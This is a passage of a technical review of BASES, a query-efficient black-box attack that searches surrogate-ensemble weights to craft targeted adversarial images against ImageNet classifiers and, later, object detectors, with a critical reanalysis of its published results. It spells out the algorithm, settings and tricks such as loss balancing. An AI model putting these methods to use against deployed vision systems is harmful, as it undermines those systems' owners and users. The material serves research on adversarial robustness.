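Here "arg min" means the image x within the perturbation limit that makes the sum smallest. The attacker has all N surrogates, so solving this problem takes computing time but no queries.

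The outer problem is to find the weights whose image does best on the victim, written f_v:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \, L\big(f_v(x^*(w)), t\big)$$

The attacker uses one query for each weight vector it tries. This is a form of bilevel optimisation, in which testing a candidate for the outer problem requires solving the inner problem first.

The perturbation generator, which Cai and colleagues call a perturbation machine, solves the inner problem. It takes a photograph and a weight vector, runs a fixed number of projected gradient steps on the weighted loss, and returns the resulting image, so the solution is only approximate. According to Cai and colleagues, an image made with arbitrary weights will often fool all the surrogates but may still fail on the victim. The attacker cannot tell from the surrogates alone which of these images to prefer, and uses the queries to find out.

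Each gradient step uses only the signs of the combined slopes, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number has no effect on the image. An attacker with 20 surrogates is therefore searching over 19 ratios between weights. The rule that the weights must sum to 1 matters mainly because it stops them from drifting up or down as a group, which would change the relative size of later weight changes.

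The signs also rule out the usual way of solving the outer problem, following the slope of the victim's loss with respect to w. From a fixed starting point, the generator can produce only finitely many images, because it moves each pixel by a fixed amount a fixed number of times. A small enough change in w reverses no signs and gives the same image. The victim's loss as a function of w therefore consists of tiny flat steps, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Even an attacker who had the victim's parameters would learn nothing from that slope. The attacker has to change w enough to reverse the direction in which many pixels move, and then compare the results.

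### One round of the search

The full algorithm for one photograph, with N surrogates and a weight step η, goes as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1/N, generate an image and send it to the victim. Stop if the victim returns the target label.
2. Pick one surrogate, either in turn or at random. Make two copies of the weight vector, one with this surrogate's weight raised by η and the other with it lowered by η. Rescale each copy so that its weights are non-negative and sum to 1.
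3. Generate one image from each copy and send both to the victim. Stop if either succeeds.
4. Compute the victim's loss for the two images. Keep the weights and the perturbation that gave the lower loss, and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

Step 1 of BASES is an ordinary ensemble transfer attack with equal weights. The method has not yet adjusted the weights at this point, so only successes after the first query can count as evidence for the weight search.

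Changing one number at a time is called coordinate descent. Chen and colleagues had used it in ZOO on small batches of pixels. With coordinate descent, BASES can change a weight after every two queries to the victim model, instead of using 40 queries to measure the effect of all 20 weights before changing any of them.

In step 4, the attacker compares the two new images only with each other and moves to the better one, even if both are worse than the current image. SimBA, introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses a stricter accept-or-reject rule. Applied to weights, a rule like that would never accept a worse image and would often save the second query. But it could get stuck if no single weight change helped, whereas a BASES attacker always moves to one of the new images.

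Later descriptions leave some doubt about which rule to use. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) extended the method to object detectors in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*. They write that in every round they select the weight value that gives the smallest victim loss, which would also allow the attacker to keep the old value.

Apart from checking for success, BASES uses the target model's scores only to determine which of two losses is lower. Each round therefore yields one binary answer for two queries, and rounding or rescaling the scores does not affect the comparison as long as the order of the two losses stays the same. With label-only access, however, the attacker cannot tell which of two failed images has the lower loss.

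### A worked example

The following example uses three surrogates, A, B and C, and a weight step of 0.1. The losses are invented. The attack is targeted, so a negative loss means the victim returns the target label.

| Query | Change | Weights of A, B, C | Victim's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.20 | Fails |
| 2 | Raise A | 0.394, 0.303, 0.303 | 1.45 | Discard |
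| 3 | Lower A | 0.259, 0.370, 0.370 | 0.90 | Keep |
| 4 | Raise B | 0.236, 0.428, 0.337 | 1.05 | Discard |
| 5 | Lower B | 0.288, 0.300, 0.412 | 0.95 | Keep |
| 6 | Raise C | 0.262, 0.273, 0.465 | −0.20 | Success |

To raise A's weight for the second query, the attacker adds 0.1 to it, which gives weights of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.333. These sum to 1.1, so the attacker divides each by 1.1. To lower A's weight, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from it and divides all three by 0.9. The image made with less weight on A has the lower loss, so its weights become the new starting point in this first update.

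The new weights reverse the sign of the combined slope at some pixels, so the generator moves those pixels in the opposite direction. In a real photograph, this happens at many pixels at once, and the victim's loss reflects their joint effect.

In the second update, both new images have a higher loss than the current 0.90, but the attacker still keeps the one at 0.95. This does little harm here because lowering B also increases C's share when the attacker rescales the weights. C's weight has already risen from 0.333 to 0.412 before the attacker adjusts it directly. The next image, with C raised further, succeeds on the sixth query, so the attacker doesn't need to try lowering C.

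### Settings and computing time

For their main ImageNet experiments, Cai and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of surrogates, N | 20 |
| Weight step, η | 0.005 |
| Gradient steps per image | 10 |
| Pixel change per gradient step | 4.8 |
| Perturbation limit per pixel | 16 |
| Query budget per photograph | 50 |

The weight step is a tenth of the initial weight of 0.05, and Cai and colleagues report that its exact value mattered little. For the pixel step they used 4.8, three times the 1.6 needed to move a pixel from its original value to the limit of 16 in ten steps in the same direction. A pixel can therefore reach the limit on its fourth step, and the projection stops it from going further. More pixels end up at the limit this way, which made the attack more successful.

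The surrogates came from Torchvision, a public software library that at the time offered 56 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues began with the four kinds of network that Huang and Zhang had used to train TREMBA (VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet). They expanded the set to 10 and then to 20, adding models from other families for variety. The last 10 included a vision transformer and more members of families already in the set, such as ResNet-50 and VGG-13.

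Each image sent to the target requires ten gradient steps on 20 surrogates, or 200 gradient computations. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, this took about 18 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for ten surrogates and 2.4 for four. An attack that uses all 50 allowed queries therefore takes about 15 minutes per photograph. GFCS computes at most one surrogate gradient for each image it sends, so BASES does roughly 200 times as much computing per query.

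For most attackers this is a good trade. The victim's owner can count, charge for and restrict queries, but cannot control how long an attacker computes between them. The two images in each round do not depend on each other, so an attacker with two GPUs could generate them at the same time. Unlike TREMBA, BASES needs no training in advance. A defender who expects a rapid burst of queries might overlook one image every 18 seconds.

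### How far 50 queries can move the weights

With 20 surrogates, one full pass takes 41 queries, one for the initial image and two for each surrogate. The nine queries left in a budget of 50 allow four more rounds, with one query left over. If the attacker takes the surrogates in turn, four of them get a second adjustment and the other 16 get only one.

Each adjustment is small, and the weights stay close to their equal starting values throughout the attack. Raising one weight by 0.005 and rescaling gives that surrogate a weight of 0.0547 and the other 19 a weight of 0.0498 each. Rescaling in later rounds also shifts the weights slightly. Even if every round favoured the same surrogate, its weight would rise only to about 0.066 by the end of the query budget. If every round went against it, its weight would still be about 0.036.

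In an overview diagram by Cai and colleagues, the weights move from 0.33 each to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 by the sixth query, while the victim's loss falls from 1.5 to −2.5. The diagram must be schematic, because with 20 surrogates and a weight step of 0.005, even an attacker who raised the same surrogate's weight every round would need more than 300 rounds, and so more than 600 queries, to bring it to 0.8.

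Small changes in the weights can still produce visibly different perturbations, because the generator amplifies them. If the surrogates' slopes at each pixel are roughly independent and similar in size, raising one weight from 0.05 to 0.055 reverses the first gradient step at about 0.7% of pixel values. In a 224 × 224 picture, that is around a thousand of the 150,528 values, each of which ends up 9.6 units from where it would have been. The remaining nine gradient steps start from a slightly different image and add further differences. The attacker compares the two losses to find out whether these differences help against the victim.

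The generator's starting perturbation may also change between queries, along with the weights. It is zero for the first image. After every round, the attacker stores the winning perturbation and its weights, and the overview diagram has an arrow marked "Re-initialize" that leads back to the generator. The pseudocode does not specify the starting perturbation for later rounds, but presumably the generator continues from the stored one.

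If so, the first image gets ten gradient steps and each round adds another ten, which makes 250 after 24 rounds. Some of the improvement from one query to the next could then come from the extra optimisation on the surrogates, and would have occurred even with fixed weights. The final image would also depend on the order in which the weights changed, so two attacks could reach the same weights but produce different images. Describing BASES as a search over 19 ratios would then be slightly too simple.

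Under the other reading, every image starts again from the original photograph, so the weights alone determine the image, as the notation x*(w) implies. Cai, Tan and Asif's description fits this reading somewhat better, since they solve the inner problem again after each change of weight, but they don't say where the solver starts. One could separate the two effects by running the same number of gradient steps with equal weights, sending the victim an image after every ten steps, and counting how many attacks succeed.

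### Plots of the victim's loss over the weights

To show why adjusting the weights should help, Cai and colleagues plotted the victim's loss for ensembles of three surrogates: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Because the three weights sum to 1, each combination is a point on a triangle with one surrogate at each corner. The closer a point lies to a corner, the more weight that surrogate has. At a corner, that surrogate has all the weight, so the attack is an ordinary transfer attack from one model. Points along an edge use two surrogates, and the centre weights all three equally.

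For each point, the researchers generated an image using that point's weights and coloured the point by the victim's loss, from blue for low to red for high. A BASES attack with three surrogates starts at the centre and moves a short distance each round, ideally towards the blue. Raising a surrogate's weight and rescaling moves the point directly towards that surrogate's corner, and lowering the weight moves it directly away from that corner.

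They published three of these triangles, one for VGG-19 and two for ResNet-34 on different photographs. They mainly conclude that, in many cases, an arbitrary choice of weights does not fool the victim, so the attacker has to adjust them. The plots are good evidence that the weights can determine whether the attack succeeds, because the victim, the photograph and the surrogates stay the same within each triangle.

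The plots are weaker evidence for how the search behaves in practice. There are only three, and each victim had a surrogate from the same family (VGG-16 for VGG-19 and ResNet-18 for ResNet-34). The plots also cover all possible weights, while an attack with 20 surrogates and 50 queries stays near the centre, so a large blue region close to a corner would not help it.

The researchers could draw the triangles only because they could query their own copies of the victims without limit. Sampling the weights in increments of 0.05 takes 231 images for three surrogates and would take about 69 billion for 20. An attacker therefore can't map the landscape and has to rely on local comparisons, which are a reasonable guide only if the loss changes fairly smoothly apart from the tiny steps that the signs create.

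A triangle also describes only one photograph. BASES returns to equal weights for each new photograph, discarding what the attacker learned from earlier ones, whereas Suya and colleagues had suggested keeping whichever ensemble did best on the first few. Carrying weights over could save queries for an attacker with many photographs if good weights depend mainly on the victim, but would not help if they depend mainly on the photograph.

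### Which images the search can reach

The attacker can only send images that the generator produces from some choice of weights. If none of those images fools the victim, more queries won't help. Earlier attacks that searched over coarse grids or compressed codes had the same limit, but BASES searches over far fewer numbers, 20 compared with TREMBA's 1,568.

With so few weights, the attacker can test a change to each one within the query budget, which is impossible with 268,203 pixel values. The share formula from Cheng and colleagues' analysis supports this, although it applies only loosely here because the weights act on the image through signs. When the number of directions d is as low as 19, a few dozen queries recover most of the part of the victim's gradient that those directions contain. Success then depends almost entirely on how large that part is, and therefore on the choice of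 surrogates.

Adding surrogates helps the search only if their gradients differ. With a single surrogate there are no weights to adjust, so the generator returns the same image every time. Twenty identical copies of one network would be no better, because their gradients agree at every pixel and reweighting them changes nothing. The nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues found are therefore useful for a weight search, because each surrogate moves the image in a different direction.

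Cai and colleagues therefore name diversity as a condition for the method, and list as a limitation that the ensemble's images must span a large enough space. They also describe that space as dense with adversarial images, which would explain why targeted attacks with 20 surrogates took only about three queries or fewer on average. An attack that ends on its third query has adjusted only one weight, by a tenth. In such cases successful images must lie very close to the equal-weight image, so the attacker barely has to search.

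A victim unlike most of the surrogates, such as an adversarially trained one, is a harder case. Suya and colleagues had proposed concentrating the attack on the hardened surrogates, and in principle a weight search could shift weight toward them based on the victim's responses. But the published settings allow only a small shift. If two of the 20 surrogates were hardened, their combined weight would start at 10% and could reach only about 13% within 50 queries. An attacker who suspected a hardened victim would do better to start with most of the weight on those two surrogates, or to use a much larger weight step.

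## What the 2022 experiments show, and what they leave unexplained

In their main test, Cai and colleagues used BASES to run targeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers from Torchvision, with 20 surrogates and at most 50 queries per photograph. The attacks succeeded on 95.9% of photographs against VGG-19, using 3.0 queries on average, and on 99.4% against DenseNet-121 and 99.7% against ResNeXt-50, using 1.8 queries on average for each. TREMBA, which searches a learned code of 1,568 numbers, and GFCS, which tries surrogate gradients one at a time, succeeded less often and needed at least 30 times as many queries. Untargeted attacks with BASES took one or two queries and succeeded more than 99% of the time.

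The attacks averaged 1.8 queries, so many must have ended on the first query, before any weight changed. The headline figures therefore combine how often the equal-weight image transfers with how much the search adds when that image fails.

### What the averages count

The average query count for VGG-19 must cover only the successful attacks. A failed attack uses the whole budget of 50 queries, so the 4.1% that failed would add 0.041 × 50 = 2.05 to an average over all attacks. The successful attacks would add at least 0.96, even if each took a single query. The overall average would then be at least 3.0, and in fact higher, because nearly half of the attacks on VGG-19 needed more than one query.

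In their 2019 experiments on starting points, Suya and colleagues divided all queries, including those used in failed attacks, by the number of successful attacks. The last column below shows the same measure for the BASES results.

| Victim | Success rate | Average over successes | Total queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9% | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

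Five queries per adversarial image is still very few, but an average over successes depends on the query budget, which matters when comparing attacks. A photograph that needs 200 queries counts as a failure and drops out of the average if the budget is 50, but counts as a success and raises the average if the budget is 1,000. A cleaner comparison would give the share of photographs on which each attack succeeds within 10 queries, within 50, and so on.

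### How much the first image achieves

On the first query, 54% of the attacks on VGG-19 and 75.5% of those on DenseNet-121 succeeded. Cai and colleagues do not report separate results for the other photographs, but we can calculate them from their rates and averages by subtracting the first-query successes.

| | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the first query | 54% | 75.5% |
| Succeeded later | 41.9% | 23.9% |
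| Failed within the budget | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Average queries for the later successes | 5.6 | 4.3 |

For DenseNet-121, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of photographs and averaged 1.8 queries per success, which is 0.994 × 1.8 = 1.79 queries per photograph attacked. The first-query successes account for 0.755 of that, which leaves 1.03 for the 23.9% that succeeded later, or about 4.3 queries each. The VGG-19 estimate is less certain because the 54% first-query success rate comes from only 100 photographs. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 44% to 64%, which would mean the later successes took an average of between 4.7 and 7 queries.

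Ordinary transfer accounted for more than half of the successes on VGG-19 and about three-quarters of those on DenseNet-121. This transfer alone is a large advance over earlier work. Cai and colleagues cite about 20% as the best targeted transfer rate of an earlier attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps. That attack had different surrogates and victims, so the comparison is rough, but a set of 20 varied surrogates clearly produces images that transfer well before the attack adjusts any weights.

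With later queries, the attack also succeeded on about nine in ten of the photographs where it had at first failed against VGG-19, and on nearly all of those where it had failed against DenseNet-121. It is unclear why the later queries were so effective.

### The same first images, refined pixel by pixel

The failed first images may have been so close to success that almost any further search would have succeeded. Cai and colleagues tested this with a start-and-refine attack that ran a pixel-space search from the same starting images as the weight search. They used Square Attack, which changes the image in randomly placed square patches and keeps a change only if it lowers the victim's loss.

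On DenseNet-121, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.5% to 83.8%, while the weight search raised it to 99.4%. Square Attack thus solved about a third of the remaining photographs, and took 238 queries on average for each of those. The weight search solved nearly all of them with about four. (The average for the combined attack, 24.5 queries, again makes sense only if it leaves out the failures.)

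Square Attack was a reasonable choice for comparison. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) survey 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and rate random-search attacks of this type as the best at finding perturbations within a fixed limit when the attacker sees all the scores. The result therefore shows that not every competent search would do as well from these starting points.

The comparison with Square Attack doesn't show that the choice of weights made the difference. Square Attack stops using the surrogates once it has its starting image. Each patch it adds also overwrites part of the pattern that the surrogates produced, so it may remove some of what brought the image close to success. In a weight search, every image sent to the target is newly generated using all 20 surrogates. The comparison shows that keeping the surrogates involved helps, as TREMBA and GFCS had already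 suggested. GFCS would be a stronger baseline if it started from the same initial images, because it also keeps using surrogate gradients.

### How much the scores can have contributed

A BASES attacker uses the victim's scores only to choose which of two failed images to keep, and first does so after the third query. The images for queries 2 and 3 are made by raising and then lowering one surrogate's weight, regardless of the victim's scores for the first image. A success on either is therefore a successful retry that made no use of the scores.

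On DenseNet-121 the later successes took 4.3 queries on average, so a typical one involved at most one or two of these decisions. If every query after the first had the same chance of success, it would be about 30%, and half of the later successes would come on query 2 or 3. On VGG-19 the same assumption gives a chance of about 22%, with four in ten of the later successes coming on those two queries. The chance surely varies between photographs, which tends to make early successes more common for a given average number of queries.

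We can also put a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve without the scores. Suppose this attacker runs the same search but tosses a coin in each round to decide which image to keep. The first three images are the same as in the real search. Those for queries 4 and 5 are the same half the time, those for queries 6 and 7 a quarter of the time, and so on. So if BASES succeeds on a photograph at query 4, the coin-tossing attacker also succeeds by then at least half the time, and may succeed when the toss goes the other way too.

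| | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| First query alone | 54% | 75.5% |
| Coin tosses, lowest possible given the averages | about 67% | about 86% |
| Coin tosses, lower limit if each query has an equal chance | about 77% | about 92% |
| Search with the victim's scores | 95.9% | 99.4% |

The second row assumes the distribution of queries that is worst for the coin-tossing attacker, with nearly all later successes on query 4 or 6. That pattern is implausible, so the third row is probably closer to the truth. Based on the third row, the scores account for at most about 8 percentage points on DenseNet-121 and 18 on VGG-19, and the rest comes from transfer and repeated attempts.

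These limits are calculated from published averages, and an experiment would be better evidence. Cai and colleagues report no run with fixed weights, random weights or a random choice between the two images. Each would need only a small change to the search.

An attacker who adjusts the ensemble weights at random needs to know only whether each image fooled the target model, and the model's predicted label shows that. If the estimate is right, a defender who returned labels but hid the scores would remove less than half of the attacker's gain.

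### Retries, extra steps and small changes in weight

Retries succeed so often, despite changing the weight of one surrogate by only a tenth, partly because the generator amplifies small changes in weight. If the first image missed by a small margin, a somewhat different image made from the same surrogates has a fair chance of crossing the target model's decision boundary.

The retries may also be better optimised. If each round continues from the stored perturbation, an image sent as query 4 or 5 has had 30 gradient steps instead of ten. Ten is very few for a targeted attack. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks uses 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones. The larger pixel step in BASES makes up for some of the difference. Even so, 20 more steps with equal weights might well have been enough for many of these photographs.

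Either account fits the fact that the weights barely change. When an attack on DenseNet-121 succeeds on query 4 or 5, the attacker has kept one weight change and is trying another. In their survey, Suya and colleagues classify the search for ensemble weights, together with retraining, as a way of improving the surrogates so they transfer better to the victim. This is a natural reading of the method, but changing two of 20 weights by about a tenth can hardly make the ensemble resemble the victim much more.

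Cai and colleagues' other tests weakly support the same conclusion. Neither the size of the weight step nor the order in which the attacker picks the surrogates made much difference, and changing one weight at a time gave success rates as good as a full gradient step on all the weights. One would expect these results if success depended on producing a few different images, whereas if it depended on moving towards the right weights, the step size should matter and a better measurement of the direction should help.

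These null results may also be due to a ceiling effect, since no change of settings can much improve an attack that already succeeds on more than 95% of photographs. A smaller perturbation limit or a less familiar victim model would make the tests more informative.

The triangular plots of the target model's loss remain the best evidence that weights matter, but they cannot show whether a search that stays close to equal weights finds good weights or just benefits from a few more attempts.

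Wang and colleagues' benchmark adds indirect evidence, because it includes two attacks that adjust the surrogates' weights without querying the victim. AdaEA adapts the weights during the attack, and SMER chooses them by reinforcement learning. On untargeted attacks with four surrogates, averaged over eight ordinary models and five defences, a plain ensemble with equal weights succeeded 66.8% of the time, AdaEA 67.1% and SMER 65.3%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adaptive weights and gradient regularisation outperform a plain ensemble. In their own results, three of the four attacks they cite for this have a lower average success rate than the plain ensemble, and the fourth, AdaEA, is 0.3 points higher.

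So no weights seem to be better in general, at least none that these attacks can find from the surrogates alone. If reweighting helps, it must be because certain weights suit a particular victim or photograph. A weight search relies on this, and the victim's answers could help find those weights. But the benchmark is also consistent with near-equal weights all working about equally well, and with the later successes in BASES coming from trying a variety of images.

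### More surrogates

Cai and colleagues compared ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 surrogates and found that attacks using larger ensembles succeeded more often. They expected this, since more surrogates should improve transfer and give the attacker more ways to vary the image.

However, a larger ensemble changes several things at once. The first image transfers better because it has to fool more models, the search has more weights to adjust, and the ensemble is more likely to include a model closely related to the target model. The success rate after 50 queries reflects all three effects, so by itself it is weak evidence of how well the search works.

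With 50 queries, the attacker can adjust every weight about six times in an ensemble of four surrogates, but can adjust most weights only once in an ensemble of 20. The larger ensemble still did better, which suggests that the images the generator can produce matter more than how thoroughly the attacker searches among them. If careful tuning were the main source of success, the smaller ensemble should have gotten more out of its queries.

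How the surrogates were combined also made some difference. Cai and colleagues tried a weighted sum of the models' probabilities, of their raw scores and of their losses, and summing the losses worked best. Replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, gave similar results. These choices affect the first image as much as the later ones.

### Was the comparison fair?

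According to Suya and colleagues' survey, researchers in this field repeatedly make unfair comparisons between new attacks and older ones, which may assume less knowledge of the target model or lack surrogates. To show how much this matters, Suya and colleagues gave surrogate models to a weak baseline from one published comparison. The baseline then did well enough to overturn the claim that the new attack was better.

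The comparison between BASES and TREMBA is similarly unbalanced, because the TREMBA generators learned from four surrogates while BASES had 20. The more natural comparison is with the four-surrogate version of BASES, which used the same kinds of network and was weaker than the version used for the headline results. TREMBA would be slow to train with 20 surrogates, but an attacker would have to train it only once for each target label.

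The comparison with GFCS is difficult because the two methods start querying at different stages. GFCS starts from the unaltered photograph and tests every small step with a query to the victim. BASES takes ten gradient steps on 20 surrogates before its first query. Much of the factor of 30 may therefore come from doing the early work offline, which a GFCS attacker could also do. Working offline does save queries, but that saving comes from ensemble transfer and does not require a search over weights.

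The choice of victims also favoured the attack. The 20 surrogates included VGG-16 and VGG-13, which are shallower versions of the victim VGG-19, as well as relatives of the victims DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. All of these models were trained on the same photographs with the same 1,000 labels, and the surrogates and victims came from the same library. A company's private classifier may differ from public models in all these respects.

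It is hard to say how much the related surrogates helped. VGG-19 had at least two and was still the most resistant of the three victims, so similarity to the surrogates can't be the only factor. One could test their effect by replacing each victim's related surrogates with unrelated models, keeping the ensemble at 20, and running the attack again.

The model versions may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues point out that Torchvision has since updated its ResNet models with parameters trained using stronger data augmentation. They report that the new versions are harder to fool and recommend using them in evaluations. Cai and colleagues most likely attacked the older versions, because their published code lists version 1.11 of PyTorch, the software Torchvision runs on, which came out before the update. Of their three victim models, this mainly concerns ResNeXt-50, which is closely related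 to the ResNets.

Finally, a perturbation limit of 16 is generous. Huang and Zhang had used 8 in their targeted tests of TREMBA. The higher limit is common in work on transfer, and it need not favour any one attack if all the attacks in a comparison share it. But it makes targeted transfer much easier, so it probably raises the share of attacks that succeed before the search begins. A lower limit would leave more photographs unsolved after the first query, and so would test the search more clearly.

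Even so, an attacker with 20 public models can produce a targeted adversarial image against a victim of this kind in a few queries. The doubts are about how far this result extends to other victims and how much the weight search contributes to it.

### What a single query can achieve by 2026

A first-query success rate of 54% or 75.5% for targeted attacks looked very high in 2022, but no longer does. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has the same perturbation limit of 16 and includes an attack called L2T ("Learn to Transform"), which alters the image before each gradient computation and learns which combination of alterations to apply. L2T used one ResNet-50 as its only surrogate and received no feedback from the target model. Its targeted success rates are shown below, beside those of M3D, which trains a network to generate the perturbations, and a plain equal-weight ensemble attack.

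| Victim | L2T | M3D | Plain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.5% | 89.2% | 40.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 84.3% | 60.5% | 0.9% |
| PiT (transformer) | 75.3% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| ViT (transformer) | 41.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

The plain ensemble attack appears to have used ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, since its success rates on them were 98.9% to 99.7%. L2T used only one surrogate but did far better, especially against transformers. How the attacker computes the gradient can evidently matter more than the number of surrogates.

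L2T's 80.5% on VGG-16 is not directly comparable with the 54% on VGG-19, because Cai and colleagues attacked different victims and may have used different photographs. Still, L2T had no VGG network among its surrogates, whereas BASES had two. L2T also succeeded 88.6% of the time on MobileNet-v2, another convolutional network.

The two attacks also had unequal computing time. L2T ran for 300 steps, while the first BASES image, made with equal weights on the surrogates, had only ten. Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare transfer attacks by running time, since an attacker wants the best result in the time available and has no reason to stop after a fixed number of steps. When they did so, some attacks could run for more steps and succeeded more often. By this standard, the first BASES image had far too little time. At the speed Cai and colleagues report, 300 steps on all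 20 surrogates would take about nine minutes, less than the 15 minutes a search takes when it uses all 50 queries.

BASES also used a basic gradient method, which takes projected steps without momentum or image transformations. In Wang and colleagues' untargeted tests, an attack of this kind had the lowest average success rate among the gradient-based attacks, 27.7%, while L2T averaged 76.4%. A weight search works with any generator that accepts weights, so an attacker could replace the basic method with one like L2T and leave the rest of the search unchanged.

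That would make the first query much more successful against ordinary convolutional networks, leaving less room for the search to improve the results. The search could help more against ViT, where L2T fails on nearly six photographs in ten. A convincing test of weight search today would therefore start from a strong generator with equal surrogate weights, give this baseline as much computing time as the search, and attack a victim unrelated to any of the surrogates. It would also include the coin-tossing attacker, to separate the benefit of using the victim's scores from the benefit of trying again.

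## From classifiers to object detectors, segmentation and newer systems, 2022 to 2026

A weight search needs only surrogates whose losses the attacker can add up, so in principle it also works on vision models that are not classifiers. An object detector, for example, returns a box around each object it finds in a photograph, with a category such as "car" and a confidence score. In 2023, Cai, Tan and Asif extended the method to detectors and to segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel. For detectors, they also had to put the surrogates' losses on a common scale, which had not been necessary for classifiers.

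### Why equal weights fail for detectors

A classifier gives the whole image one label, while a detector labels each object it finds. In the targeted attacks on detectors, the attacker picks one detected object, such as a person, and tries to make the victim model report a different category there, such as a car. The attacker chooses a category that the victim did not detect anywhere in the original image, so that an object already present cannot count as a success. The attack succeeds if the victim reports the target category in a box whose intersection over union with the original object's region (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is more than 0.3.

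Most classifiers train on the same loss, cross-entropy, so their losses are similar in size. Detectors' training losses vary with their design. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, so its loss has terms for the proposals, the categories and the box positions. YOLOv3 predicts everything in one pass, so its loss has no proposal term. Cai, Tan and Asif used each surrogate's own training loss and found that YOLOv3's loss in targeted attacks was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's.

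With equal weights, the sum is then almost entirely YOLOv3's loss. Suppose YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1, and their slopes at some pixel are +0.6 and −0.02. Relative to its loss, Faster R-CNN's slope is twice as steep (2% per unit compared with 1%). But the slopes add up to +0.58, so the attack lowers the pixel's value, as it would without Faster R-CNN. In the experiments, with a perturbation limit of 10, images made with equal weights fooled YOLOv3 91.5% of the time and Faster R-CNN only 27.9% of the time, although both were surrogates.

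### Balancing the losses, then searching

The remedy is to give each surrogate a weight inversely proportional to its loss:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

Here L_i is surrogate i's loss for the photograph and the target, and α_i is its weight. Multiplying α_i by L_i gives the average of all the losses, which is the same for every surrogate. For the two detectors in the example:

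| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60 | 1 |
| Weight | 61 / (2 × 60) = 0.508 | 61 / (2 × 1) = 30.5 |
| Weighted loss | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Slope at the pixel | +0.6 | −0.02 |
| Weighted slope | +0.305 | −0.61 |

The weighted slopes add up to −0.305, so the pixel now goes up. These weights sum to about 31 instead of 1, but only their ratio matters.

If the weights stay at their initial values while the generator runs, the balanced sum measures each loss as a fraction of its initial value, so halving Faster R-CNN's loss counts as much as halving YOLOv3's. But the formula equalises the losses, not their gradients, so a surrogate with a large but flat loss would still have too little influence. The formula probably would not have solved the problem that Suya and colleagues met in 2019, when normal surrogates crowded out hardened ones, because those losses presumably start at similar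 sizes and the normal models' losses fall faster.

Balancing uses no queries. If the balanced image does not fool the victim model, the attacker adjusts one weight at a time. Cai, Tan and Asif treat this search as equivalent to BASES when it starts without balancing. They write the victim's loss in the same form as the surrogates' losses but do not explain how an outsider would compute a detector's training loss from a list of boxes. An attacker might have to use the confidence scores in the list instead.

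### What each step adds

The main test used 500 photographs from Pascal VOC, each containing two to six objects, with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. The table shows targeted success rates, with a limit of 10, for the surrogates and for two of the five victims, RetinaNet and DETR (a transformer-based detector).

| Attack | Tries allowed | RetinaNet | DETR | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) |
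|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 1 | 11.6% | 5.6% | 27.9% | 91.5% |
| Weight search alone | 5 | 24.3% | 15.4% | 61.4% | 99.4% |
| Balancing alone | 1 | 30.9% | 12.2% | 71.1% | 85.7% |
| Both | 5 | 53.2% | 29.0% | 86.0% | 96.9% |

On the other three victims, the full attack succeeded between 47.2% and 57.4% of the time. The two steps reinforce each other. On RetinaNet, the search alone adds 12.7 points and balancing alone adds 19.3, but together they add 41.6. This is probably because a search that starts from badly mismatched weights uses its few queries on variations of nearly useless images.

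The rows with a search allow five tries and the others only one, so the table does not separate the benefit of using the victim's answers from the benefit of trying again. The balanced image is the first query of the full attack, so on RetinaNet the search adds 22.3 points with up to four more queries. If the rounds work as in BASES, an attacker who chose at random instead of using the scores would keep at least half of these later successes, by the same reasoning as for the ImageNet tests. The scores would then account for at most roughly 11 of the 22 points, and probably fewer, because Cai, Tan and Asif report that success rose most in the first two steps and levelled off towards ten queries.

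The first image looks even less impressive in their test of ensemble size. With Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate, the attack succeeded on RetinaNet 31.3% of the time, presumably in one try, since a single surrogate leaves no weights to change. Adding YOLOv3 with equal weights cut this to 11.6%, and balancing brought it back to 30.9%. Across the five victims, the balanced pair's first image did between 4.4 percentage points worse and 2.2 points better than Faster R-CNN alone. So balancing mostly reversed the drop caused by adding the second surrogate. Having two surrogates helped in the later queries, when the attacker could vary their weights.

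Changing the weights should help the attack on one surrogate at the expense of the other. In the surrogate columns, balancing had this effect, but the weight search improved the attack on both. With both balancing and the weight search, images fooled Faster R-CNN 86.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% when it was the only surrogate. Reweighting can't explain this increase, because Faster R-CNN already had all the weight when it was used alone. The later images may have had more gradient steps, if the generator continues from the previous perturbation, or having five tries may have raised the success rate on the surrogates as well.

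With five surrogates instead of two, success within five queries rose to 68.9% on RetinaNet and 53.2% on DETR, even though five queries are enough to test changes to only two of the five weights. Raising the perturbation limit to 30 also helped, with the two-surrogate attack succeeding 78.9% of the time on RetinaNet and 58.8% on DETR. That attack did much worse on photographs from COCO, which has 80 object categories instead of VOC's 20. At a limit of 10, it succeeded 31.7% of the time on RetinaNet and 15.4% on DETR.

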